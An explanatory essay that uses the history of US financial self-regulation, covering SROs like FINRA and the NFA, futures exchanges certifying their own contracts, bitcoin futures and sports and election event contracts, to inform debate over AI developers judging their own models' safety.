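# What financial self-regulation shows about AI developers certifying their own safety

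## Self-regulation, self-certification and why governments allow them

Self-regulation is any arrangement in which the firms of an industry write, apply or enforce at least some of the rules they work under. It ranges from unenforced promises to private bodies that can fine a company or bar it from its market. US finance has relied on the stronger forms since the 1930s. An industry-funded private regulator polices stockbrokers. Futures exchanges, where traders buy and sell contracts on the later price of goods such as wheat or oil, certify that the contracts they list are legal. Large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold. All of them answer to a government supervisor, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for stocks and bonds or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. Developers of advanced AI now judge the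 safety of their own products too, mostly without such a supervisor, so the record of financial self-regulation has become evidence in an argument about AI.

### Four jobs

Any rule about a product, or about how a firm behaves, leaves four jobs for somebody to do:

- writing the standard
- judging whether the product or firm meets it
- checking that judgment
- punishing a false one

Regulatory arrangements differ mainly in who holds each job.

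| Arrangement, with an example | Writes the standard | Judges | Checks the judgment | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval: a new medicine | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA | The FDA, in the same review | The FDA and the courts |
| Self-certification: a new futures contract | Congress and the CFTC | The exchange that will sell it | The CFTC, mostly after trading starts | The CFTC |
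| Supervised SRO: a futures broker | The National Futures Association (NFA), subject to CFTC review | The NFA | The CFTC | The NFA, subject to CFTC review |
| Voluntary pledge: an AI company's safety policy | The company | The company | Nobody with a duty to | Customers, partners and public opinion |

Under prior approval, a firm may not offer a product until a regulator approves it. A drug company runs its own trials and submits the data, but the FDA decides whether the company can market the drug. The AI Now Institute, in *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, attributed the agency's effectiveness to this control over market entry. Judging and checking merge here because the agency does not take the company's word for the result.

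Under self-certification, a firm formally states that its product meets the rules, and that statement itself lets the product go ahead. A US futures exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a new contract, but exchanges typically certify instead, according to the agency's Federal Register notice *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024). Under the federal regulation *Listing products for trading by certification* (eCFR), the CFTC must receive the exchange's filing by the opening of business on the business day before trading starts. The filing contains the contract's terms, an analysis of why they comply with the law, and the certification that they do. CFTC staff can ask for more evidence, and the commissioners can halt the listing while they pursue the exchange for a false certification. The CFTC expects exchanges to carry "primary responsibility" for compliance, while it watches the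 market, reviews contract terms and brings enforcement cases.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members' industry, usually under a supervisor. The National Futures Association (NFA) does this for the US derivatives industry, which includes futures brokers and the large banks that deal in swaps. Its president described its work to a House committee in *Testimony of Thomas W. Sexton* (2025). About 2,850 firms belong. The NFA's board adopts the rules, its staff examine the members, and its disciplinary panels can fine, suspend or expel them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can strike down or change any rule, can review any disciplinary decision, and regularly inspects how well the NFA enforces its rules. Membership is compulsory for these firms because, Sexton said, those least likely to comply would otherwise stay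 out, or would leave as soon as the NFA began to discipline them.

The NFA also offers a small example of how to check a judgment. In late 2011 and early 2012, customers of two futures brokers lost money because of staff misconduct. Brokers now report every day how much they owe their customers, and since 2013 the NFA and CME, the large Chicago exchange group, have confirmed the balances each day directly with the banks that hold the funds.

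In a purely voluntary pledge, firms do the writing and judging themselves, and the other two jobs may not get done. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, uses three reference cases for industry self-regulation, which are the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, the companies' own scaling policies, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Such schemes rely on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms for enforcement. A voluntary group can bind its own members, but it has no power over companies that don't join.

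Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sit near this end of the range. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have each published a frontier safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if a model has them. The company writes the policy, tests the model and decides whether the result allows a release. A futures exchange does something similar when it certifies a contract, but it certifies against somebody else's rules, and a supervisor can punish it for a false answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares the "system card" that a developer publishes about a model to a company's financial statements, which outside auditors check. By July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*,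 the White House was reviewing a proposal for an AI body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' SRO.

People use "self-regulation" both for self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which judge other firms, and for self-certification, in which a firm judges itself. Thomas (2026) based his case for an AI regulator on this difference in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that a lab that holds itself to a strict standard falls behind competitors that don't, whereas a body with compulsory membership can hold every lab to the same standard. Some institutions do both, such as a futures exchange that certifies its own contracts and polices the traders on its market. A good record in one role is weak evidence about the other.

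### How US finance came to rely on SROs

In both securities and futures, private rulebooks came before federal law. New York brokers formed the country's first organized stock market with the Buttonwood Agreement of 1792, and by 1820 the New York Stock Exchange had detailed by-laws for its members. The crash of 1929 and the Senate hearings that followed exposed the exchange's failure to investigate market manipulation. Congress responded with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let the exchanges keep regulating their own members but required them to register with the new SEC. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Cato Institute reused the phrase in an August 2026 essay on AI regulation.

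Dealers who traded outside the exchanges took longer to organize, and their first attempts failed. *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (Peirce, 2015) recounts that President Roosevelt gave legal force to an industry code in 1934, but the Supreme Court soon struck down the statute behind it. Investment banks formed a voluntary association in 1936. The SEC later wrote in its 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* that this experience had convinced both the agency and leading bankers that an industry body needed official legal status to be effective. The Maloney Act of 1938 provided that status, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act the following year. In 1975 Congress required SEC approval for SRO rules and gave the agency clear power to amend them, and in 1983 Congress made NASD membership compulsory. The NASD merged with part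 of the New York Stock Exchange's regulator in 2007 to form FINRA.

Self-regulation in futures markets developed similarly. An 1859 Illinois charter gave the Chicago Board of Trade authority over its members, according to the official history of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The Grain Futures Act of 1922 made exchanges responsible for preventing price manipulation as a condition of doing business, and from 1968 the government could suspend an exchange that failed to enforce its own rules. The 1974 law that created the CFTC also allowed for a private regulator covering the whole industry. The National Futures Association (NFA) began work in that role in 1982.

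### The case for delegating

Cost was a major consideration for Congress when it passed the Maloney Act. It reasoned that regulation by government alone would require "a pronounced expansion" of the SEC, more branch offices and a large increase in public spending. Industry fees now fund FINRA's entire budget, which Thomas puts at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

For almost two decades, the US had direct government supervision of some brokers alongside self-regulation. Congress gave the SEC the power in 1964 to directly supervise brokers who chose not to join the NASD, and by 1983 its staff were inspecting about 600 of them. The SEC then asked Congress to close the program. Peirce relates that SEC staff later explained that direct supervision was not the best use of the agency's resources, and that fixing its weaknesses in rulemaking and data collection would take more money. This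 is about as close as the history comes to a side-by-side comparison of the two systems, but the judgment came from an agency that wanted to give up the work, and it was based on resources rather than on how customers fared.

Another argument for self-regulation is that it draws on expertise. According to the SEC, securities trading was so complicated that Congress wanted the people writing and enforcing the rules to be close to the business. The International Council of Securities Associations (ICSA), an industry group, adds that firms comply more readily with rules that draw on the industry's own experience. That is plausible, but ready compliance can also be a sign that the rules require little.

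Another reason to allow self-regulation is speed. A minor FINRA rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A full rewrite of a rule often takes a few months, according to Thomas. That is very fast for a legislature, though slow for a software company.

SROs can also go further than the law. They can hold members to broad duties, such as "just and equitable principles of trade", that would be hard to write into a statute. Sexton's best example concerns foreign-currency dealers who sold to the public in the early 2000s. Fraud was rampant, but federal appeals courts ruled that these trades fell outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The dealers had registered as futures brokers, however, so they had to belong to the NFA. They made up less than 1% of its members but accounted for more than half of its emergency actions. With the CFTC's approval, the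 NFA wrote an anti-fraud rule and higher capital requirements for them, which filled the regulatory gap until Congress acted in 2008. Sexton was defending his own organization, but the episode shows that an SRO can regulate conduct outside its supervisor's jurisdiction.

Most of these arguments concern SROs, and the case for self-certification is narrower. The exchange that designed a contract presumably knows it better than anyone, and the public saves the cost of a full review. But the exchange mainly gains time, because it can list a product one business day after filing.

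### The case against

Funding a regulator through industry fees produces these savings, but it also makes the regulator depend on the firms that pay the most. In its 2004 review, the SEC noted that one exchange, the NSX, had received about 47% of its transaction charges from a single member in the previous year. The SEC worried that such an exchange would go easy on its largest customers or avoid writing rules that disrupted their business, though it called this evidence anecdotal. This dependence is a reason to expect weak enforcement, but it would take a different kind of study to show that enforcement was weak.

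Expertise has a similar drawback. Staff who learn how a market works from the firms in it may come to see the market as those firms do. In the past, members also controlled many SRO boards and key committees. Regulators and scholars call it capture when a regulator ends up serving the firms it is supposed to restrain. A large SEC study of 1961 to 1963, prompted by problems on the floor of the American Stock Exchange, described something similar. It concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and that their regulatory work falters without the "pointed stimuli" of a vigilant supervisor.

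Besides being too lenient, an SRO can favor its leading members over their competitors. The SEC found that in the 1990s the NASD ran special sweeps against day-trading firms that the dominant dealers disliked, but was far less aggressive about the dealers' own violations. Rules can also favor large firms, less visibly, by setting requirements that they meet easily and small firms cannot. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) warns that AI self-regulation could entrench a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. He would accept an SRO only as one part of AI regulation.

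The obvious remedy is to make the private body more independent of its members and supervise it more closely, but this has drawbacks too. Peirce argues that FINRA has moved so far in this direction that it no longer counts as self-regulation: the industry cannot hold it to account, and neither can Congress, the president or the courts in the way they can a government agency. The Cato Institute essay argues that a lightly supervised private body may wield public power that nobody controls, while heavy supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that delegation was meant to avoid. These arguments don't show that delegation is a mistake, but they do suggest that its advantages shrink as the safeguards grow, so how fast or cheap an SRO is depends on how much supervision comes with it.

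Self-certification largely avoids the conflicts of interest that arise when competitors judge one another. Its own conflict is more direct, because the exchange that certifies a contract will earn fees from trading in it. The CFTC has only one business day to notice a problem before that trading begins.

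## Futures exchanges that certify their own contracts

The one-day wait dates from 2000. For the quarter-century before, a US exchange generally could not list a futures contract until the CFTC had approved it. Exchanges have since certified thousands of contracts themselves. Few people outside the industry noticed until December 2017, when two Chicago exchanges certified bitcoin futures.

### Approval and the economic purpose test

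Government control over new contracts grew in stages. According to Reiners's *Bitcoin Futures* (2018), exchanges set their own terms without interference until 1936, when they had to start submitting their rules to the government. In 1968 the Secretary of Agriculture gained the power to reject contract terms. The 1974 law that created the CFTC required exchanges to get the agency's approval for new terms and gave the agency 180 days to decide. Saule Omarova's law review article *License to Deal* (2012) traces this requirement to Congress's worry that excessive speculation was harming the markets in the underlying goods.

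An exchange also had to show that each contract "will not be contrary to the public interest". The House of Representatives had wanted proof that businesses could use the contract to discover prices or to hedge. (A baker hedges by buying wheat futures, so that a gain on the futures offsets a rise in the price of flour.) Congress adopted the Senate's broader wording, but the committee that reconciled the two bills wrote that this wording included the House's "economic purpose" test. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, describes how the agency applied the test. Under a 1975 guideline, exchanges had to show that commercial users could reasonably be expected to rely on the contract for pricing or hedging more than occasionally. In 1992 the agency stopped requiring exchanges to show part of this separately, because a well-designed contract usually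 made its purpose obvious.

The CFTC never used the test to prohibit a contract. In the 1980s and 1990s it approved futures on stock indices, consumer prices, catastrophe insurance, barge freight rates and the temperature in Atlanta. Exchanges still resented the process. An official of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange told Congress in 1982 that it was "very costly and time consuming". An advisory committee that the CFTC set up had already objected to the test in 1976. Futures prices guide decisions about what to grow, store and consume, so in the committee's view any contract that people actively trade benefits the economy unless it has a flaw. The committee wanted the CFTC to refuse a contract only after finding that trading in it would harm the public.

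The CFTC concludes from this history that the test was difficult to apply and had little relevance to deciding which contracts to prohibit. The agency has a reason to read the history that way, because its 2026 proposal rejects the idea that Congress meant to revive the old test for event contracts. An approval requirement can also work without any refusals, because an exchange that expects to be refused may redesign the contract or never submit it. A count of prohibitions would include neither case.

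### The 2000 Act and the steps today

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which became law in December 2000, repealed the public interest requirement and made approval optional. It replaced detailed rules with broad "core principles" for exchanges and let them list a contract by certifying that it complied. The CFTC had begun accepting certifications a little earlier. The CFTC (2002) list of authorized contracts includes a cottonseed future that the Minneapolis exchange certified on May 8, 2000 and opened for trading three days later.

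An exchange now goes through the following steps, under section 5c(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Regulation 40.2:

1. It designs the contract and checks it against the law, including the core principles, of which there are now 23. The one that matters most for a new product is Core Principle 3, which allows only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation".
2. It files the terms, analysis and certification with the CFTC, along with the intended listing date. The eCFR text also requires the exchange to attach the documents behind its analysis or cite its data.
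3. It posts the filing on its own website at the same time, minus anything it wants to keep confidential.
4. It opens trading on the next business day, unless the commissioners step in.

CFTC staff can still ask for more evidence after trading has started. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* lists what they may request, such as a description of the market in the underlying commodity. That description can draw on studies by academics or government bodies. This guidance is what remains of the 1975 guideline. It now concerns manipulation, and an exchange no longer has to show that anyone needs the contract.

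The CFTC has few ways to stop a listing in advance. It can halt one during a false-certification case or stay one while it petitions to change the contract's terms, and the commissioners must make either decision themselves. It has more options once a contract is listed. It can sue the exchange for breaching a core principle, and under the U.S. Code a violation is grounds for suspending an exchange for up to 180 days or revoking its registration. The agency also keeps its emergency powers. But it cannot block an ordinary contract on public interest grounds. Congress restored that power in 2010 only for certain event contracts, such as those on war or gaming.

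Novelty alone is not a ground for delay either. This is odd, because the same section of the statute does treat novelty as a ground for delaying an exchange's *rules*:

| | New contract, certified | New rule, certified | New contract, sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal wait | One business day | 10 business days | Up to 90 days, or longer if the exchange agrees |
| Extra time for "novel or complex" issues | None | Up to 90 days | None beyond the agreed extension |
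| Public comment | Not required | At least 30 days, if the CFTC takes the extra time | Not required by the statute |

An exchange that rewrites its trading rules can face a longer review than one that introduces a new asset. The law still requires prior approval in one case, when an exchange wants to materially change the terms of certain farm contracts in which traders already hold positions, presumably because those traders agreed to the old terms.

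An exchange can use the approval route in the table, Regulation 40.3, for a new contract or, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary submission of new products for Commission review and approval* (2013), for a dormant one. The CFTC must approve the contract unless it finds a violation of the law. The exchange applies the same standard when it certifies a contract itself, according to a CFTC fact sheet (2017). Asking for approval therefore gives an exchange some legal comfort but may delay the contract by three months, so it's no surprise that almost all exchanges certify instead.

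### How many contracts, and what became of them

Reiners used CFTC data to count new products from 2000 to 2017. In 2000, the CFTC approved 23 products and exchanges certified 24. Exchanges began to use certification heavily in 2002, and by the time he wrote, they used it exclusively. The scale for yearly totals in his chart runs to 2,500.

Many of the contracts that exchanges certify are variations on existing products. The CFTC product database shows that on August 29, 2001, exchanges certified small-sized futures on two well-known stock indices, the Dow and the Russell 2000. A 2004 CFTC list shows that the New York Mercantile Exchange certified a batch of energy contracts on a single day, including separate contracts for gasoline, heating oil and jet fuel on the US Gulf Coast and for jet fuel in Rotterdam. They were due to start trading two business days later. In a count of products,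 each of these contracts has the same weight as the first bitcoin futures contract.

The totals also leave out what happened after listing, including what share of certified contracts attracted regular trading, how many proved easy to manipulate, and how many the exchange withdrew. The CFTC's lists give dates of certification and listing, and Reiners counts launches. Without comparable figures for approved and certified contracts, the rise in listings after 2000 cannot show whether quality went up or down.

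Reiners does suggest one large harm. He argues that self-certification let many poorly understood derivatives into the market before the 2008 financial crisis and so helped cause instability, though he concedes in a footnote that its precise role is unknown. The usual criticism of the 2000 Act concerns a different part of it, which deregulated derivatives traded privately, outside the exchanges. Those derivatives grew more than sevenfold between 2000 and mid-2008, but no exchange had to certify them to the CFTC, so the crisis is poor evidence against Regulation 40.2.

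Reiners notes that self-certification had largely escaped academic and press scrutiny before bitcoin. A major disaster in a self-certified contract would probably have attracted scrutiny, but a string of small failures might not have.

### Why ordinary contracts cause little trouble

A futures exchange has reasons besides CFTC oversight to be careful about the contracts it lists. Each trade goes through a clearinghouse, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Traders deposit margin with it to cover likely losses. Its clearing members, which are large banks and brokers, guarantee their customers' trades and pay into a shared guarantee fund. If a default uses up the fund, they may have to pay more. Because these firms can lose money when a badly designed contract leads to defaults, they have a strong reason to scrutinize what the exchange lists.

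Self-regulation by futures exchanges is older than federal regulation. The common law refused to enforce speculative futures contracts, so the early exchanges enforced them privately by requiring members to guarantee the performance of every trade. The members who wrote the rules therefore also paid when a trade failed, so they watched one another's finances closely.

It also helps that outsiders can check most contracts. Exchanges must publish settlement prices and trading volumes every day. A future on the S&P 500 settles at the level of the index, which anybody can look up, and to manipulate it a trader would have to move the share prices of America's largest companies. Outsiders would soon notice if an exchange falsely certified a contract like that as hard to manipulate.

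Finally, most failed contracts do little harm. The 1976 committee observed that they usually just go untraded. The exchange has wasted its design work, but hardly anyone else loses anything. A regulator that lets such a contract through by mistake therefore does far less damage than one that approves a harmful drug.

All this depends on the product being fairly familiar. Exchanges need good price history to set margin well and a sound market to produce a reliable settlement price. If a contract becomes very popular in its first week, nobody has time to learn from a small failure.

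### Bitcoin futures in December 2017

On December 1, 2017, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the CBOE Futures Exchange (CFE) certified bitcoin futures, and the Cantor Exchange certified a simpler contract with a fixed payoff. In a statement that day, the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission called bitcoin "a commodity unlike any the Commission has dealt with in the past" (CFTC, 2017). Small exchanges with little trading had certified bitcoin derivatives since 2014. The new futures would trade on exchanges run by two of the largest exchange groups in the world, and ordinary investors could buy them through online brokers.

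The CFTC had much more than a day's warning. CFE had approached it in July, and both exchanges had sent draft terms, which staff discussed with CFE for four months and with CME for six weeks. In a background paper published about a month after the certifications, the CFTC (2018) called this process "heightened review". The exchanges and their clearinghouses had agreed to:

- demand unusually high margin
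- report traders with positions of five bitcoins, or even fewer
- obtain trading data from the platforms where people buy and sell bitcoin itself
- watch those platforms for odd price movements, and investigate when necessary
- share settlement data with CFTC staff, and time the launches so that staff could monitor them minute by minute

No statute provides for heightened review, and Reiners found no mention of it before that paper. He suspects that the agency came up with the name afterwards. The review amounted to informal prior approval, in which the CFTC could ask for changes but had little power to insist on them. The exchanges cooperated, perhaps because they deal with the CFTC on everything else they do.

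FIA, the futures industry's trade association, complained to the CFTC on December 6 that clearing members would bear "the brunt of the risk" through the guarantee funds (*Open letter regarding the listing of cryptocurrency derivatives*, 2017). The exchanges and clearinghouses decided what to list, and some had not consulted their risk committees, on which clearing members sit. FIA wanted a public discussion of margin levels, trading limits, and whether bitcoin should have its own guarantee fund.

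The CFTC replied that big banks and brokers could protect themselves by refusing to trade bitcoin futures, asking their customers for more margin, or speaking up in the risk committees. This only partly answers the concern, because a firm that stays away from bitcoin still shares in the losses if another member defaults, as FIA had already pointed out, and it can't speak up in a committee that nobody consults. The agency's own analysis was more convincing. Its staff had run stress scenarios and estimated that defaults in these contracts would not have a significant impact on a clearinghouse. They also found no widespread support in the market for a separate fund, and the CFTC had no authority to require one. Cantor's contract raised none of these concerns, because traders had to deposit the full amount they could lose.

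The margin on CME's bitcoin futures shows how hard it was to judge the risk in advance. CFTC rules require enough margin to cover losses at a 99% confidence level, based on an appropriate period of past prices. CME first told the agency that it was considering a range from 27% of a contract's value to the mid-30s. It had settled on 35% by the time it certified the contract, then raised that to 47% on December 12, five days before the launch, because bitcoin had become so volatile. The final figure was more than ten times what CME required for corn. CFTC staff maintained that even 27% would have met the rule. Reiners objects that they relied on five years of data for an asset that had only passed $1,000 in February 2017. He has a point about the rule, which was a weak guide to the risk of something so new. But CME, whose own clearinghouse was at risk, set its margin well above the legal minimum.

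CFE's contract opened on December 10, and within two and a half hours a 10% price jump triggered an automatic halt. Bitcoin reached about $20,000 on December 17, the day CME launched its own contract, and then fell to roughly $11,400 within a month. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco attributed the fall to the futures, which for the first time gave pessimists a way to bet against bitcoin. The president of CFE's parent company disagreed, noting that few contracts were outstanding. Even if the researchers were right, futures markets are supposed to let pessimists trade.

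### Could the CFTC have said no?

The CFTC wrote that it could stay a certification only on limited grounds, such as a false statement, and that it had found no such grounds. Reiners disagrees, but part of his argument rests on a misreading. He cites the agency's power to pause a filing that raises "novel or complex" issues, but the U.S. Code gives it that power over exchange rules, not new contracts.

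Reiners's better argument concerns Core Principle 3. Bitcoin futures settle in cash, at a reference price taken from bitcoin trading platforms. A trader with a large futures position can try to push up bitcoin's price at settlement, accepting a small loss on the bitcoin to make a much larger gain on the futures. CFE took its settlement price from a daily auction on one platform, Gemini, and Reiners says that auction often failed to sell any bitcoin. CME combined prices from four platforms, which is harder to distort. CME also held two of the seven seats on the committee that oversaw its reference price, including the chair.

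Reiners accuses the CFTC of examining the contracts while ignoring manipulation in the underlying bitcoin market. By contrast, the SEC had refused an exchange permission to list a bitcoin fund because of manipulation in that market. If the CFTC had reached the same view, it could have challenged the certifications as false and stayed the listings in the meantime, but only if it was prepared to accuse two major exchanges of certifying something untrue. Under prior approval, it could have rejected the contracts after finding a violation, without making that accusation.

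When Reiners finished his article in late 2018, he knew of no case in which losses on bitcoin futures had exceeded the margin. He agreed that the market was still too small to threaten the financial system, but he warned about what might happen if it kept growing.

### Whether to bring back prior approval

Reiners wants Congress to abolish self-certification for commodity derivatives and restore the system of 1974 to 2000. He thinks two more ambitious plans would also improve on the present rules. Omarova would require a firm to prove that a complex product has an economic purpose, that the firm can manage its risks, and that it won't endanger the wider financial system. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl propose an FDA-style agency that would ban products whose social costs outweigh their value.

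The old system would probably have done little about bitcoin futures. It had never blocked a contract for lack of economic purpose, and bitcoin futures would have been a hard first case because they let people bet against a bubble. The clearing members worried most about margin levels, which Reiners reports were largely excluded from CFTC review before 2000. The old system would have given everyone more time, which has some value, but blocking more contracts would take a stricter test like the one Omarova proposes. Her test would require regulators to predict which products are useful, and the 1976 committee doubted that they could do this without holding up innovation.

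There is a good case for letting exchanges certify ordinary contracts themselves. Reviewing each item in a batch of fuel contracts for 90 days would use up staff time and teach the CFTC very little. Regulation 40.2 lets exchanges certify some swaps as a class if they use the same pricing method as a product already on the market. Certification also keeps the responsibility with the exchange, which cannot defend a bad contract by saying the government approved it. In bitcoin's case, the CFTC added that a refusal would not have ended the speculation and would have left the agency without a view of the underlying market. That view was a real but modest benefit, because the platforms that shared data handled only a small part of bitcoin trading. The system still has support inside the agency. *CFTC regulator criticises ‘steady erosion’ of self-certification process* (Rosenvinge, 2024) reports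 that a senior CFTC official objected in September 2024 to one of the agency's recent approvals as a step away from self-certification.

FIA accepted that the one-day process suited standardized products, and did not ask for prior approval of every contract. It objected that the law treats unusual products the same way. Congress could fix that fairly easily by applying the existing pause for novel or complex rules to novel or complex contracts. The CFTC would then have had up to 90 days to review bitcoin futures, with at least 30 of them open to public comment, and the small-sized Dow contract could still have gone ahead the next day.

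## Sports and election contracts certified by the exchanges that sell them

The argument over bitcoin futures was mostly about risk, but exchanges have also used the one-day procedure for products that may be illegal in many states. These products, called event contracts, pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract that pays $1 when the New York Knicks win is trading at 60 cents, traders put the team's chances at about 60%. The exchanges that sell these contracts, also known as prediction markets, treat them as derivatives under federal law. Many state officials consider them ordinary bets, which state gambling laws tax, restrict or ban.

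Futures exchanges reached sports and election contracts through a series of small steps, most of which seemed justifiable on their own, according to *Event Contracts Are a Step Too Far for Derivatives Regulation* (2025), by Ilya Beylin, a law professor at Seton Hall. Beylin went through the CFTC's product database and found that exchanges moved from crops to currencies and interest rates, then to stock indices, and in the mid-2000s to contracts with a yes-or-no payoff. A January 2024 filing was for a contract on how many MIT professors the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman would accuse of plagiarism. Beylin thinks such contracts have moved away from the original purposes of futures regulation, hedging and pricing.

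### The special rule for event contracts

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis, Congress gave the CFTC a way to stop some event contracts. Section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, known as the special rule, covers contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or anything illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC "may" determine that such a contract is contrary to the public interest, in which case no exchange can list it. The agency can add similar activities to this list only by issuing a regulation.

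The word "may" means the commission doesn't have to act. Brian Quintenz (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz on ErisX RSBIX NFL Contracts*, pointed out that even a contract on terrorism is legal if the commission stays silent, which it can lawfully do. Summer Mersinger (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Commencement of 90-Day Review*, noted that an exchange doesn't have to certify that its contract serves the public interest. That judgment belongs to the commission, so nobody makes it if the commission doesn't.

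The CFTC confused matters with Regulation 40.11, which dates from 2011 and bars exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the five activities. The statute contains no such blanket ban. The regulation also sets up a 90-day review, during which the CFTC asks the exchange to hold the contract back. The agency declined to define "gaming" and promised to consider products case by case.

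The only legislative history on what Congress meant by gaming is one Senate exchange, which Dan Berkovitz (2021) quotes in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Related to Review of ErisX Certification*. Dianne Feinstein asked whether the CFTC could act against contracts used mainly to speculate. Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the committee responsible, said that it could and should. She gave contracts on the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament as examples that had no real commercial purpose. In 2012 the CFTC decided that election contracts were gaming too, which stopped an exchange called Nadex from listing them.

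### ErisX's football contracts

On December 15, 2020, the CFTC received a certification from another exchange, ErisX, for three contracts on National Football League games. The contracts matched the standard sports bets on which team wins, the margin of victory, and the total points scored. The Supreme Court had struck down the federal limits on sports betting in 2018, and half of the states had since legalized it. ErisX argued that licensed bookmakers now needed a way to hedge. A bookmaker with too many bets on one team could use the contracts to offset its losses if that team won. ErisX planned to let only bookmakers, stadium owners, vendors and professional market makers trade them.

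Eight days later the CFTC told ErisX that the contracts might involve gaming and began a 90-day review, which drew 25 comment letters. Staff then drafted an order to ban the contracts on the grounds that they involved gaming, had no proven use for hedging and could promote sports gambling. The commissioners voted one at a time, starting with the most junior. ErisX withdrew its certification hours before the voting could finish, so the order never became public.

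Two commissioners published their views anyway. Berkovitz was willing to allow sports contracts that businesses would use to hedge, but he thought ErisX had not shown that they would. The bookmakers' trade association had told the CFTC that some of its members expected little use from the contracts. Berkovitz also objected to keeping the public out, because exchanges must offer impartial access. But opening the market to everyone would have made the contracts look even more like bets.

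Quintenz would have voted against the order. He considered the special rule unconstitutional because Congress had not told the commission when to review a contract or what the public interest meant. He also objected that staff could go on applying the unpublished reasoning in private talks with other exchanges, where neither the public nor the commissioners would see it.

The review gave the commissioners time to examine the contracts before anyone could trade them, but it took three months to deal with three contracts from one exchange.

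### Kalshi and the control of Congress

Kalshi, which began operating in 2021, sells event contracts to the general public. In July 2022 it asked the CFTC to approve contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, a slower process than certifying them itself. The agency received more than 200 comment letters. Ten months later, after three extensions that Kalshi requested while it discussed changes with CFTC staff, the agency had not approved the contracts. Kalshi then withdrew the request and certified revised contracts. These required traders to buy in blocks of 5,000, to discourage casual betting, and barred members of Congress, their staff, and employees of campaigns and major polling firms from trading.

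The commission responded in June 2023 with a second 90-day review. Mersinger dissented. She thought an election was plainly not a game, and that it was unfair to treat Kalshi's improvements as a reason to start again. That September the commission banned the contracts. Its chairman, Rostin Behnam, argued that the CFTC has to police fraud and manipulation in the markets underlying its contracts and could not sensibly do so when the underlying market was a political contest.

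Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled in its favor. The court held that gaming "requires a game". Within weeks, customers of Kalshi and another firm, Interactive Brokers, could trade on who would win particular states in the presidential election. The CFTC later dropped its appeal. The case narrowed the agency's power to stop event contracts, though the court's definition of gaming still covered contracts on actual games.

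### Sports contracts since 2025

In early 2025 Kalshi began listing contracts on sports, the subject of all three of Senator Lincoln's examples. The CFTC let them trade, though its staff advised exchanges, brokers and clearinghouses to make contingency plans in case states took action (CFTC, 2025). In February 2026 the CFTC withdrew that advisory and a 2024 proposal to specify which contracts counted as gaming, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

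Trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025. The CFTC describes this as a small share of the futures market, whose contracts had a notional value of around $31 trillion. But the number of contracts matters more than their value to the staff who review filings. Beylin explains that automation and standard paperwork have made event contracts cheap to launch. In *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, August 2026), he writes that Kalshi and its competitors have been "inundating" the agency with certifications.

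The product numbers in the CFTC's database give a rough idea of the growth. The Ackman contract, from January 10, 2024, is number 52,151. A contract on presidential pardons from November 8 of that year is number 53,989, and Beylin's August 2026 article cites a contract on a drug trial with the number 61,151. If the agency numbers products in order, exchanges of all kinds added about 1,800 products in the first ten months and more than 7,000 in the next 21, so the monthly rate nearly doubled. This may understate the growth, because one certification can cover many contracts.

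Clearing members have less reason to scrutinize event contracts than ordinary futures, because customers usually pay in full upfront and a default would cost other firms little. Customers can also trade directly with the exchange, without a broker who might object to a badly designed contract.

Settlement can also be less reliable. In a letter to the CFTC, Beylin (2026) points out that ordinary futures settle on prices that reflect thousands of independent trades, using methods that exchanges have refined over years. Many event contracts appear only once, and the exchange must judge for itself what happened. Some depend on what one person says at a press conference or whom the president pardons. People close to that person may know the outcome in advance, and the person can change it. Beylin bases this argument on how the contracts work rather than on a count of abuses, but it identifies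 a risk that barely exists for a future on the S&P 500.

The CFTC has started to address the problem of tracing suspicious trades. In November 2026 it finalized a rule that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting starting on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

### More contracts than staff could review

The CFTC first responded to the growing number of certifications by cutting paperwork. From June 2026 it let exchanges file one set of documents for several closely related contracts instead of many identical copies. *CFTC 'streamlines' self-certification process amid prediction boom* (Srinivasan, 2026) linked the change to an "explosion" of certifications over the previous two years. According to Mondo Visione, CFTC chairman Michael Selig called it a "common-sense change" that would reduce burdens on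 both sides.

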